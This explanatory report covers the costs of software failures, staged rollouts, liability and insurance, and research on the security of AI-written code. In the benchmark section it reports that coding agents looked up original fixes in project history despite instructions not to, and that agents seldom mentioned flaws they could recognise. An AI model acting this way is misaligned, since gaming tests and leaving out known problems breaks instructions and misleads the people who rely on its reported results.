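A staged release sends a change to a few machines first and to more only if those keep working. The first group is often the company's own computers, followed by perhaps 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. At each stage the company watches for crashes and can withdraw the change. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the machines that crashed and then waited, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. Testing the file on its own Windows machines first would probably have spared customers altogether.

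Releasing an update to a small group first makes everyone else wait longer for protection. Suppose a security company protects 10 million computers and sends out 1,000 updates a year, and that once in ten years an update crashes every computer that receives it. Releasing updates to everyone at once then causes an average of one million crashes a year. Releasing them to 1% of computers first reduces that to 10,000. Suppose also that attackers break into 20 extra computers for every hour that the other 99% wait for an update.

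| Wait after the first 1% | Crashes avoided per year | Extra break-ins per year | Staging pays if a break-in costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 990,000 | 10,000 | 99 crashes |
| 6 hours | 990,000 | 120,000 | about 8 crashes |
| 24 hours | 990,000 | 480,000 | about 2 crashes |

These numbers are invented, but they show what the decision depends on. A break-in can easily cost a firm more than eight crashed computers do, so a wait of six hours might do more harm than good. A wait of half an hour looks worthwhile under almost any assumption. The table also understates the benefit of staging, because it counts every crash equally, and each crash costs more to repair when many computers fail together.

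Half an hour of staged rollout would have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's mistake, which crashed machines almost immediately. Staging works less well for defects that appear only under rare conditions. Amazon's race condition required an unusual delay in one program while another was cleaning up, so it might have passed through any number of stages unnoticed.

Companies are most tempted to skip staged rollouts in an emergency. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December happened while it was hurrying to protect customers from a newly announced flaw in React, a component that many websites use. It began rolling out one change gradually, but made a related change through a system that reaches all its servers within seconds, and the related change caused the outage.

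Since July 2024, CrowdStrike has released its pattern files in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them. A hospital, for example, can wait a few hours rather than risk its computers. But a staged release only works if some customers install first, and each customer is safer letting others do so. If all the cautious customers wait, the early group may include few machines like theirs, and a defect that affects only those machines will still reach them all at once.

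## What software failures cost and who pays

Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion for the CrowdStrike outage covers only a few hundred companies. Estimates of what software failures cost a whole country in a year are far larger and less reliable. Two often-quoted estimates for the United States are $59.5 billion, from 2002, and $2.41 trillion, from 2022. The second is 40 times the first largely because it counts different things, though companies also came to depend much more on software in those twenty years.

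### What the totals count

The older figure comes from NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), which the research institute RTI wrote for the agency. RTI surveyed 14 software developers and 277 users of their products in two sectors, finance and car and aircraft manufacturing. It estimated what each sector would save if developers found every bug at the stage in which they introduced it. Users would save $459 a year per employee in cars and aircraft and $362 in finance. RTI multiplied the car and aircraft figure by 25 million workers in manufacturing and construction, and the finance figure by 74 million in services, for a total of $38.3 billion. The other $21.2 billion is a saving of about $70,000 for each of roughly 302,000 software testers.

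The $59.5 billion is therefore the value of perfect testing, which nobody achieves. RTI put the gain from a feasible improvement, in which users met half as many errors, at $22.2 billion. But as a measure of what bugs cost, the $59.5 billion leaves out government, households and catastrophic failures. RTI warned that the two sectors it studied made up only 5% of the economy. It was more confident about the developers' share, because testers cost much the same in every industry, but that share depends on answers from 14 developers.

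The $2.41 trillion comes from CISQ's *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US* (2022), which Herb Krasner, a retired professor of software engineering, wrote for an industry group that sets quality standards. It equals about a tenth of US economic output, compared with 0.6% for the NIST figure. Krasner started from an estimate of $2.08 trillion for 2020, which drew on 88 online sources and expert judgement. Failures of software in use made up three quarters of that. He raised this part by 15% for inflation and assumed the other costs had not grown, which gives about $2.3 trillion. But the published total of $2.41 trillion is 16% above the 2020 estimate, so it looks as if he raised the whole sum for inflation. Either way, the increase reflects higher prices and no new measurement of failures.

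Krasner thought the true cost was higher still, citing an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $6 trillion to $7 trillion a year. The US produces 24% of world output, and 24% of $6 trillion is $1.44 trillion, or about 80% of Krasner's figure for failures in use. But many cybercrimes do not exploit a defect, and the global estimate is doubtful. The US cybersecurity agency's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (CISA, 2020) found that the two highest global estimates, one of them $6 trillion, were three to ten times the rest. Two companies that sell tools for finding defects sponsored the CISQ report.

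The newest comparable total is $600 billion a year, from *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 executives for the report, calculated the median cost of downtime as a share of revenue in each country, and applied that share to the revenues of the world's 2,000 largest companies. "Downtime" includes slow service as well as outages, and the cost includes fines, ransoms and insurance premiums. Lost revenue makes up less than a third of the cost.

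Some of the executives' answers are hard to believe. They imply that each company pays an average of $40 million a year to ransomware gangs, or $80 billion in all. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found about $800 million of such payments worldwide in 2024, or 1% of that total. It misses some payments, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

| | NIST | CISQ | Splunk |
|---|---|---|---|
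| Yearly total | $59.5 billion | $2.41 trillion | $600 billion |
| Whose costs | US developers, manufacturers and service firms | The whole US economy | The 2,000 largest companies worldwide |
| What it counts | Savings if developers caught every bug at once | Failures, cybercrime and the burden of old systems | Outages and slow service from any cause |
| Main basis | 291 responses in two sectors | An estimate for 2020, plus inflation | A survey of 2,000 executives |

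Adding these totals would count some money twice. If ransomware stops a carmaker's factories, Splunk's total would include the lost sales and the ransom, and CISQ's would include the same attack as cybercrime. Some of the money is also not lost to the economy as a whole. Customers who cannot buy from one carmaker may buy from another, and a fine moves money from a company to a government. CISA found US estimates of yearly cyber losses ranging from under $1 billion to $242 billion, with the worst cases in one simulation reaching $7.7 trillion. It concluded that none of the estimates could serve as a baseline for deciding how much to spend on security.

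### Why the average incident is misleading

Records of individual incidents are a better guide. Sasha Romanosky of RAND studied 12,000 of them, which the company Advisen had collected for insurers. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical breach cost a firm about $200,000, roughly what such a firm spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue, which Romanosky compared with the estimated 5% that businesses lose to fraud.

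Only 921 of the incidents had a usable cost figure. The median cost was $250,000, but the mean was $7.84 million. In an interview with NetDiligence (2015), Romanosky called the average cost of a breach "a very misleading figure", because a few breaches at companies such as Target and Sony cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Losses like these have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that very large losses are rare but still make up much of the total. Suppose that incidents costing ten times as much are ten times as rare. A record might then contain 1,000 incidents of $100,000, 100 of $1 million, 10 of $10 million and one of $100 million. Each group adds up to $100 million, so the largest incident costs as much as the thousand smallest combined. The median loss is $100,000, and the mean is about $360,000.

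A record ten times longer would probably also include a $1 billion incident, which would raise the mean to about $450,000. The mean keeps rising as the record grows, even though the risk has not changed. An average from a few quiet years is therefore likely to be too low for an insurer and far too high for an ordinary firm that wants to know what to expect.

Real data look much like this. The largest of Romanosky's 921 incidents cost $750 million, about a tenth of the total. The largest incident also made up about a tenth of the total in two other collections CISA reviewed, one of 252 US incidents and the other of 1,201 insurance claims. When another research firm, Cyentia, analysed a larger set of Advisen's records in 2020, the median cost was slightly lower, at $196,000, but the mean was more than twice as high, at $19.1 million.

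Barbosa, Chen and colleagues used later Advisen data on more than 170,000 events for a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's April 2024 report on financial stability. Most direct losses were around $0.5 million, but the researchers warned of extreme losses of $2.5 billion or more. The IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024) reports that the size of these extreme losses has more than quadrupled since 2017. The largest loss expected in most years is much smaller, and was $141 million in 2021, according to a passage quoted in Mexico Business News' *The IMF Warns of A Systemic Shock to the Financial Sector*. Estimates of extreme losses depend on very few events, so the fourfold rise is much less certain than the typical loss.

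Firms worldwide reported almost $28 billion of direct cyber losses between 2020 and early 2024. Barbosa and colleagues think the true total is substantially higher, because firms do not report everything and the figure excludes indirect losses. But the total would have to be around 200 times higher to match Krasner's figure of $1.44 trillion a year for the United States alone.

Computer Weekly's *AI afterburn* reports a 2026 survey by the testing company Tricentis on losses from poor software quality in general, rather than from cyberattacks. In the survey, 20% of organisations said they lose more than $1 million a year, and another 45% said they lose between $500,000 and $1 million. These are managers' guesses, and Tricentis sells a remedy, but they fit the idea that most organisations lose modest amounts.

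### Losses that no defect caused

Many of the losses in these figures have nothing to do with software defects. Victims reported $3.5 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI for 2019. Almost half, $1.7 billion, came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades someone to send money. By 2024 reported losses had grown to $16.6 billion, and the largest category was investment fraud. Better code would prevent little of this fraud. The IMF's data also include phishing and accidental disclosures, and Romanosky's data include companies that collected personal data without permission.

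Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. This gives some idea of the share of losses that defects cause, but it is a share of breaches, not of money. Even a loss that began with a defect may have other causes. For example, it is unclear how much of Equifax's bill was due to the Struts flaw and how much to the passwords Equifax had stored.

Outage figures have the same problem. The executives Splunk surveyed attributed 43% of incidents to networks and the wider IT environment, 32% to security and 24% to applications and infrastructure. Staff mistakes ranked above software failures among individual causes. Defects therefore probably account for a minority of Splunk's $600 billion estimate, even if the total is right.

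### Why the maker has little reason to prevent the loss

RAND found that a breach typically costs a firm no more than its yearly security budget. Schneier pointed out in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it therefore often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. Romanosky suggested that firms might already be spending the right amount. But the RAND study counted only what incidents cost the firms that had them, not what they cost other firms or the people whose data leaked.

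In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had argued more generally, in *Why Information Security Is Hard*, that systems are often insecure because the people who could protect them do not suffer when the systems fail. One example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so British banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security than British banks but suffered less fraud.

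Anderson thought software makers had especially weak incentives to make their products secure. People want the program that everyone else uses, so the first maker to win a large market tends to keep it. That rewards a company for shipping early and fixing the product in a later version. Buyers also cannot tell a secure program from an insecure one, so they will not pay extra for security, and a careful maker has higher costs but cannot charge more. NIST gave a similar explanation the following year, listing vendors' limited liability among the reasons for poor quality and noting that developers often do not know how good their own products are.

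Suppose a software maker could spend $1 million on a review that removes a 1% chance of a failure costing its customers $1 billion. The review would prevent an expected loss of $10 million, well worth its cost. But CrowdStrike's own costs were less than 4% of its largest customers' estimated losses. If this maker's costs were also 4% of its customers' losses, the review would save it only an expected $400,000, less than the review costs. Damage to its reputation might still make the review worthwhile, but that threat is weak if customers would find it hard to switch.

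One remedy is strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm from a defect even if the maker was not negligent. The main objection is that all large programs contain defects, and small makers could not afford to pay for the harm. OpenSSL had so little money before Heartbleed that it could not have paid for even a small part of the damage. Some volunteers would stop publishing their work. Small firms might leave the market to large companies with lawyers, which would worsen the monoculture that Geer and colleagues criticized. Customers also share the blame when they ignore a patch for months.

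This is a strong objection to making volunteers liable. It is weaker for a company that builds a free component into a product it sells, because the company earns money from the product and can pay to have the component checked. A law can also protect makers who follow recognised good practice, so they are liable for carelessness but not for every mistake.

### Contracts and insurance

At present, the customer usually pays for a software failure. Open-source licences provide the software "as is", with no warranty. Commercial contracts often limit the maker's liability to roughly what the customer paid. CrowdStrike told Delta that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, a tiny fraction of what Delta says it lost. Delta therefore needs to prove gross negligence, to which such caps often do not apply.

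Customers can buy insurance, but its limits matter most in the largest events. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies, and its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The courts held that the exclusion was meant for military action and did not cover an attack on a company through accounting software. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

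Insurers responded by rewriting the exclusions. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members that cyber policies starting from 31 March 2023 must exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A victim's cover may now depend on whether someone can show that a government was responsible. Western governments took about eight months to attribute NotPetya publicly.

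Insurers also limit their losses from events that hit many customers at once. Some set a lower maximum payout for "widespread events" or for failures at a supplier. Many pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours. A policy with that wait would have paid nothing for Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, which ended within six hours. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage. CISA calculated that insurance would cover 7% of losses in a 2017 Lloyd's scenario in which attackers exploit one flaw in many firms. These limits keep insurers solvent but leave firms to bear most of the losses from such events.

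### What the law now requires

The European Union has gone furthest in moving responsibility to makers. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, companies that sell software or connected devices have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. From December 2027 they must also design products securely and provide security updates. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and do not face fines.

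Europe's new Product Liability Directive introduces strict liability for software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence, and the maker cannot exclude this liability by contract. A missing security update can count as a defect, and the maker remains fully liable even if a hacker also contributed to the harm. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for defects in that product.

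But the directive covers only individuals, and only for injury, damage to their property and the loss of personal data files. An airline that cancels flights because of a faulty update cannot use the directive to recover lost revenue. The Cyber Resilience Act does not compensate the airline either, because its fines go to governments. The largest losses in this history fell on businesses, and European law has done the least about them.

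The United States has no general law that makes software companies liable for defects. In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed one that would have stopped companies with market power from disclaiming all liability and protected those that developed software securely, but Congress did not pass it. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so most business customers can rely only on their contracts.

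In January 2026 the White House budget office loosened the rules for suppliers by withdrawing a requirement that federal agencies collect signed statements about secure development from software makers. Each agency now sets its own terms. A company that misleads the government about its security may still have to pay. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with vulnerabilities. Illumina denied the allegations.

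## Testing whether AI writes secure code, 2021 to 2026

Under Europe's new liability rules, a company is responsible for a defect in its product whether a person or an AI system wrote the faulty code, so it matters how often AI systems write such code. Researchers have measured this since 2021. Most tests give a large language model (the kind of AI that generates text and code) tasks that are easy to do insecurely, then count how often the result is vulnerable. Published scores range from under 10% secure to over 70%. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and in the criteria for counting code as secure.

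### Copilot and two experiments with people

In June 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested it that summer for *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They wrote 89 unfinished programs that a careless programmer might complete in a way that creates a well-known kind of vulnerability, and had Copilot complete each one many times. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Adding a secure or a vulnerable example to the file also changed how secure Copilot's next suggestion was.

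The 40% is a failure rate in situations that the researchers chose because they were risky. Most code carries no such risk, so the figure does not mean that 40% of everything Copilot wrote was vulnerable. The researchers also did not have human programmers complete the same 89 programs for comparison.

Two experiments in 2022 compared people with and without an AI assistant, with different results. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford University gave 47 participants several short security tasks, such as encrypting a message. Those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. For *Lost at C*, Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C. The students with an assistant made critical security mistakes at a rate no more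 than 10% higher than the others.

The tasks may explain the difference. Perry's tasks often depended on knowing one rule, such as which encryption method is safe, so a participant could go wrong by accepting one plausible suggestion. In C, programmers manage memory by hand, and students make many mistakes doing so, with or without help. Both experiments were small and used assistants far weaker than today's.

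### Three ways to judge a piece of code

Suppose an AI system writes the caption feature of the photograph component in the first section. Static analysis would check the code for known patterns of weakness, such as the missing length check. This takes little effort, but it may report a flaw when another part of the program has already limited the length, and it may miss a flaw that follows no known pattern, such as a rule that lets any customer delete another's pictures.

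von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, point out that the accuracy of static analysis also varies with the programming language. Many scanners are paid services that change constantly, which makes results hard to repeat. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, the security company DryRun found that pattern-based scanners missed the logic and authorisation flaws that agents produce most. DryRun makes a competing kind of scanner.

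A tester can instead run the program and attack it. A successful attack means the vulnerability is real, so this method gives no false alarms. But a program that survives may still have flaws that nobody thought to attack, so the share of programs that survive is an upper limit on the share that are secure. Writing the tests and attacks for one task also takes an expert about three hours.

Other tests start from a flaw that people introduced into a real project and later fixed. The testers delete the feature that contained the flaw, ask a coding agent to write that feature again, and check whether the flaw comes back. This is realistic, but each task checks for one known flaw, and the new code may contain others. A check designed around one repair might reject code that is secure in a different way. Because these projects are public, the model may have seen the repaired code in training,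 or an agent may find it in the project's records, and either would make the score too high.

### Veracode's repeated test

Since July 2025, Veracode, an American company that sells code scanning, has repeated the test described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Each model completes 80 functions, working from comments describing what each function should do, without mentioning security. There are five tasks for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. Veracode's own static analysis then checks the answers.

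Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that 56% of answers were secure on average, compared with 55% in the first report a year earlier. Models had hardly improved at avoiding these four flaws, although the share of answers with valid syntax had risen from about half in 2023 to nearly all.

In October 2026 the average rose to 62%, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain since the series began. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, lists the results by type of flaw:

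| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Secure, July 2026 | Secure, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code uses an encryption method that attackers can break | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | A visitor's text becomes a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | A visitor's text can forge entries in the program's logs | 12% | 12.6% |

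The four October figures average 50.4%, well below 62%. Veracode uses the same number of tasks for each kind of flaw, so the two averages should match if they cover the same models. The spring update had a similar gap, 49% against 55%. The breakdowns may include older models, but Vonk found no explanation for the gap. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the rise does not show that any particular model improved.

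The best score has hardly changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place in October 2026 with 73%. Veracode described this as beating a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The test has 80 tasks, each worth 1.25 points, so the one-point gain is less than one task.

Veracode claimed in its spring update that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities. Its test cannot establish the rate for all AI-generated code, because every task in it could be solved insecurely. Veracode also profits when customers distrust unscanned code. The change in the rate over time is more useful than the rate itself, since the method has stayed the same.

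### Fifteen applications with no cross-site scripting

Veracode finds that more than four in five answers to its cross-site scripting tasks are vulnerable, but a test by Tenzai, which makes an AI hacking agent, found no exploitable cross-site scripting or SQL injection. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* names the company, and the programme of AppSec Day Israel (2026) describes the work. Five coding agents each built the same three web applications from instructions that did not mention security. The testers used static analysis and automated attacks, and a person checked every finding. They confirmed 70 vulnerabilities in total across the 15 applications.

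The agents' code often failed to clean up what visitors typed, which is the mistake Veracode's scanner looks for. But the agents had built the pages with standard frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for websites that display a visitor's text without running it as code. Veracode's scanner judged one completed function, probably without a framework around it to make the text safe, so both results can be right. A function that is harmless in one of Tenzai's applications could become a vulnerability if a programmer copied it into a page without that protection.

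Fifteen applications is also a small sample. If 18% of all such applications had an exploitable cross-site scripting flaw, a test of 15 would still find none about one time in twenty. The true rate could be well above zero, although it is very unlikely to be near Veracode's 82%.

Many of the 70 flaws were of kinds that Veracode does not test for. The agents handled simple rules about who may see or change what, but made mistakes as the rules became more complicated, even when the instructions spelled them out. They also left out defences that nobody had asked for, such as a limit on password guesses, which almost none of the applications had. So a model could score 100% on Veracode's 80 tasks and still build an insecure application.

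### Rebuilding features that people once got wrong

Besides completing single functions, coding agents read a whole project, edit several files and run tests. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced SusVibes, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for this kind of work. "Vibe coding" means telling an agent what to build and barely supervising it.

The researchers searched more than 20,000 fixes for vulnerabilities in open-source projects and turned 200 of them, all in Python, into tasks. For each task, they took the code from before the fix, deleted the vulnerable feature and had an agent rewrite it from a description. A typical solution needed about 170 lines of code in a project of more than 100,000 lines. The researchers then ran the project's ordinary tests to check whether the feature worked, and the tests that came with the original fix to check whether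 the vulnerability had returned. They had confirmed that the old vulnerable code passed the ordinary tests and failed the ones that came with the fix.

SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the best agent at producing working code, solved 61% of the tasks, but its code both worked and passed the security tests on only 10.5% of them. In one case, the agent's password-checking code responded faster for some accounts than for others, a difference that could reveal which usernames exist. An ordinary test of the login page would not detect it.

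All the agents had received a general reminder about security. Telling them the exact type of weakness to avoid didn't raise the share of solutions that were both working and secure above 10.5%, and it cut the share that worked to 56%. Some insecure code became secure, but some working, secure code stopped working. A revised version that Zhao and colleagues presented in 2026 has 186 tasks and gives similar results, with 57% of solutions working and 11.8% both working and secure.

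Endor Labs, a security company, has repeated the 200-task version with newer agents. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) found that many agents had looked up the original fix in the project's history, although they had been told not to. SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of the 200 tasks. Endor Labs removed these answers from the scores. It also excludes answers that a model had evidently memorised in training, such as those that reproduce the original programmers' long comments word for word. In September, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported a new top score.

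| Agent and model | Published | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

In April, Compagna concluded that agents were not getting better at writing safe code. The September result shows that they have improved, although more than half of the best agent's working solutions still had the flaw. Some of the gain could come from memorised answers that Endor Labs did not detect. Scores also depend on the program that runs the model. In Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, the same model's score rose from unremarkable to 29%, then the highest on the list, when the company ran it in Cursor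 instead of Claude Code.

Other tests of whether AI-written code is both working and secure give results in a similar range. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibeBench*, reconstructed the points at which programmers had introduced 105 flaws into C and C++ projects. They checked the agents' code with static analysis and by running it, and the best agent solved 23.8% of the tasks correctly and securely. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a study of four newer models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. Their code worked 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but it worked and was also free of the flaw in question only 24% to 36% of the time. Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the study but said it had no influence on the conclusions.

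Attack-based tests also show progress. AutoBaxBench, a benchmark by von Arx and colleagues, has models write the server side of web applications from scratch and then attacks the results. An AI system writes most of the tests and attacks, which cuts the human work on each new task from three hours to about 15 minutes of checking. The 40 application types come in three levels of difficulty so that the benchmark stays useful as models improve. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that newer models write fewer vulnerabilities, although some remain.

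### How agents copy flaws from existing code

In 2021, Pearce's team saw that nearby code affected Copilot's suggestions. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a study of whether a coding agent that explores a whole project will copy the flaws it finds there. They gave agents the same task several times and changed only how secure the existing code was.

The first experiment used 96 tasks adapted from AutoBaxBench. In each task, an agent wrote a web application in a folder next to up to five finished applications that it did not need. In one version the finished applications were secure, in another they had the kinds of flaw that the new application might also have, and in a third there were none. The researchers then attacked each new application. They tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol three times each on every task.

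Insecure neighbours reduced the share of applications that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, with drops of 2.1 points for Opus 5 and 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the share by an average of 4.4 points, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application had little effect, which suggests that the agents were copying particular habits rather than simply becoming careless.

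The second experiment used real C and C++ projects. The researchers deleted code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked an agent to fill the gap. Each of the 20 tasks had a secure version, in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check, and an insecure version, in which most or all of that code lacked it. The researchers then built the completed program and ran an input that had crashed the original.

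The agents wrote secure code much less often in the insecure version. The difference averaged 35.4 percentage points across five models and was at least 25 points for each. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% secure to 42%. The researchers think the effect was larger here because an agent has to read the surrounding code to fill the gap, whereas it could ignore the neighbouring web applications.

The 3.4 and 35.4 figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares insecure neighbours with none and the second compares insecure code with secure code. The web figure that matches 35.4 is 7.8, the sum of the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones. The larger effect also applies only where a project has similar code to copy. Of the 804 known flaws screened for this experiment, 253 had a close enough match elsewhere in the same project. The researchers edited the matching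 code by hand to make the secure and insecure versions, so the experiment does not show how often real projects look like the insecure one.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, which many programmers consider good practice, widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about copying bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in the secure version and 68% of the time in the insecure one. In the web tasks, the warning about copying bugs also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so it seems to have made agents rely less on all existing code.

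The researchers then asked three of the models to review their own flawed C and C++ code for bugs. On average, the models identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, with GPT-6 Astra highest at 75.8%. When the researchers asked instead why the agent had written the code that way, it said in 76.5% of its answers that it had followed other code with a similar flaw. These explanations may not give the real cause, but the controlled comparison supports them. The agents seldom warned about the flaws unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in its final message for 11.8% of its flawed solutions, Opus 5 for 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

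If agents had reviewed their work and correctly repaired every flaw they recognised, about 70% of these vulnerabilities would have disappeared. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since repairs can go wrong. Only agents that had written flawed code were asked the question, so the study did not measure how often an agent would report a flaw in sound code.

Sun and colleagues worry that each copied flaw becomes another example for the next agent to copy, so a project could become less and less secure. Their experiments cover only one step of that process. The secure versions show that existing code can also make new code safer, so repairing old flaws before giving agents new work should help. People copy nearby code too, and the study does not show whether they copy its flaws less often than agents do.

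### Missing people and missing reviews

Among these tests, only Perry's and Sandoval's experiments compared people working with and without AI. The historical benchmarks use tasks chosen because people had got them wrong, so the original programmers would have scored zero on all of them. An agent that avoids the flaw 20% of the time does better than that, but this doesn't show how agents and people compare on ordinary work. Veracode's tasks have no published human score. Its researchers have written that following data through a program is "difficult even for humans", and avoiding two of the four kinds of flaw it tests for depends on that skill.

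Most of the tests also judge the first version of the code, whereas a careful company would review, scan and test a change before release. The failure rates are therefore only one of several factors that affect how many vulnerabilities reach users. Suppose people make 1,000 changes to a program, 5% of the changes could introduce a serious flaw, and the programmers get 40% of those wrong. That creates 20 flaws, and if reviewers catch half, 10 reach users. Now suppose AI doubles the number of changes and the other rates stay the same, but the overworked reviewers catch only a quarter of the flaws. Then 30 flaws reach users. Even if the AI got only 20% of the risky changes wrong, 15 would reach users.

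Review by an AI system can be cheap. Tenzai tried three remedies on its applications: general security instructions, a second agent that added security requirements to the request, and a review by the agent that had written the code. These remedies solved many of the problems but not all. Review by people is much more expensive. Haynes estimates that Claude Fable 5.1 produced each verified secure solution for about $10, but that reviewing the whole run's output would take roughly $7,800 worth of people's time, because they cannot tell which solutions are secure without reading all of them.

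## What AI-written code has done in real software projects

Unlike benchmarks, the public records of open-source projects show whether other programmers later reject, correct or remove AI-written code. The main difficulty for researchers is that code does not show whether an AI wrote it, so each study has to identify AI-written code by a label, a trace or a guess.

### How much code AI writes

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI generated up to 30% of Microsoft's code, according to press coverage cited in *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research. *VibeGuard* (2026) reports that by late 2025 the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said the tool had written all of his contributions to it. All three companies sell AI coding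 tools, and in these statements none of the three explained how his company counted lines that AI suggested and a programmer then rewrote.

Independent estimates of how much code AI writes depend on the method. Simone Daniotti and three colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-assisted code in more than 30 million changes to open-source Python projects. The press release for their article in *Science* was titled *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted only explicit traces of AI in about 2,100 code collections belonging to AI developers, and found them in 17% of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before accepting. That is a minimum, since people can use AI without leaving a trace.

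### Twice as many changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

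AI may not have caused the whole increase. He et al. compared developers who started using AI with their coworkers in the same months, and could attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to AI. The rest came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and could reflect better models or something else. The company set no limit on AI spending, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

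The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Per developer, pull requests without human review rose from roughly two a month to about 14. *Comprehension Audits* found a similar pattern in public projects, where people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it came mostly from a few very active people. For the contributors who automated most, the review rate fell below 30%.

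Much of the extra code never becomes a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using Microsoft's records of when they adopted AI tools. It compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Those who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved changes to the code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. The number of new applications rose in four large app marketplaces, but their total use did not.

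This matters for security because code can do harm only if someone runs it. But risk has probably grown more than the number of releases, because each release may contain more code than before. Lines of code rose about 17-fold, far more than releases, although programmers may have discarded or rewritten much of that code.

### Why a low revert rate is weak evidence of security

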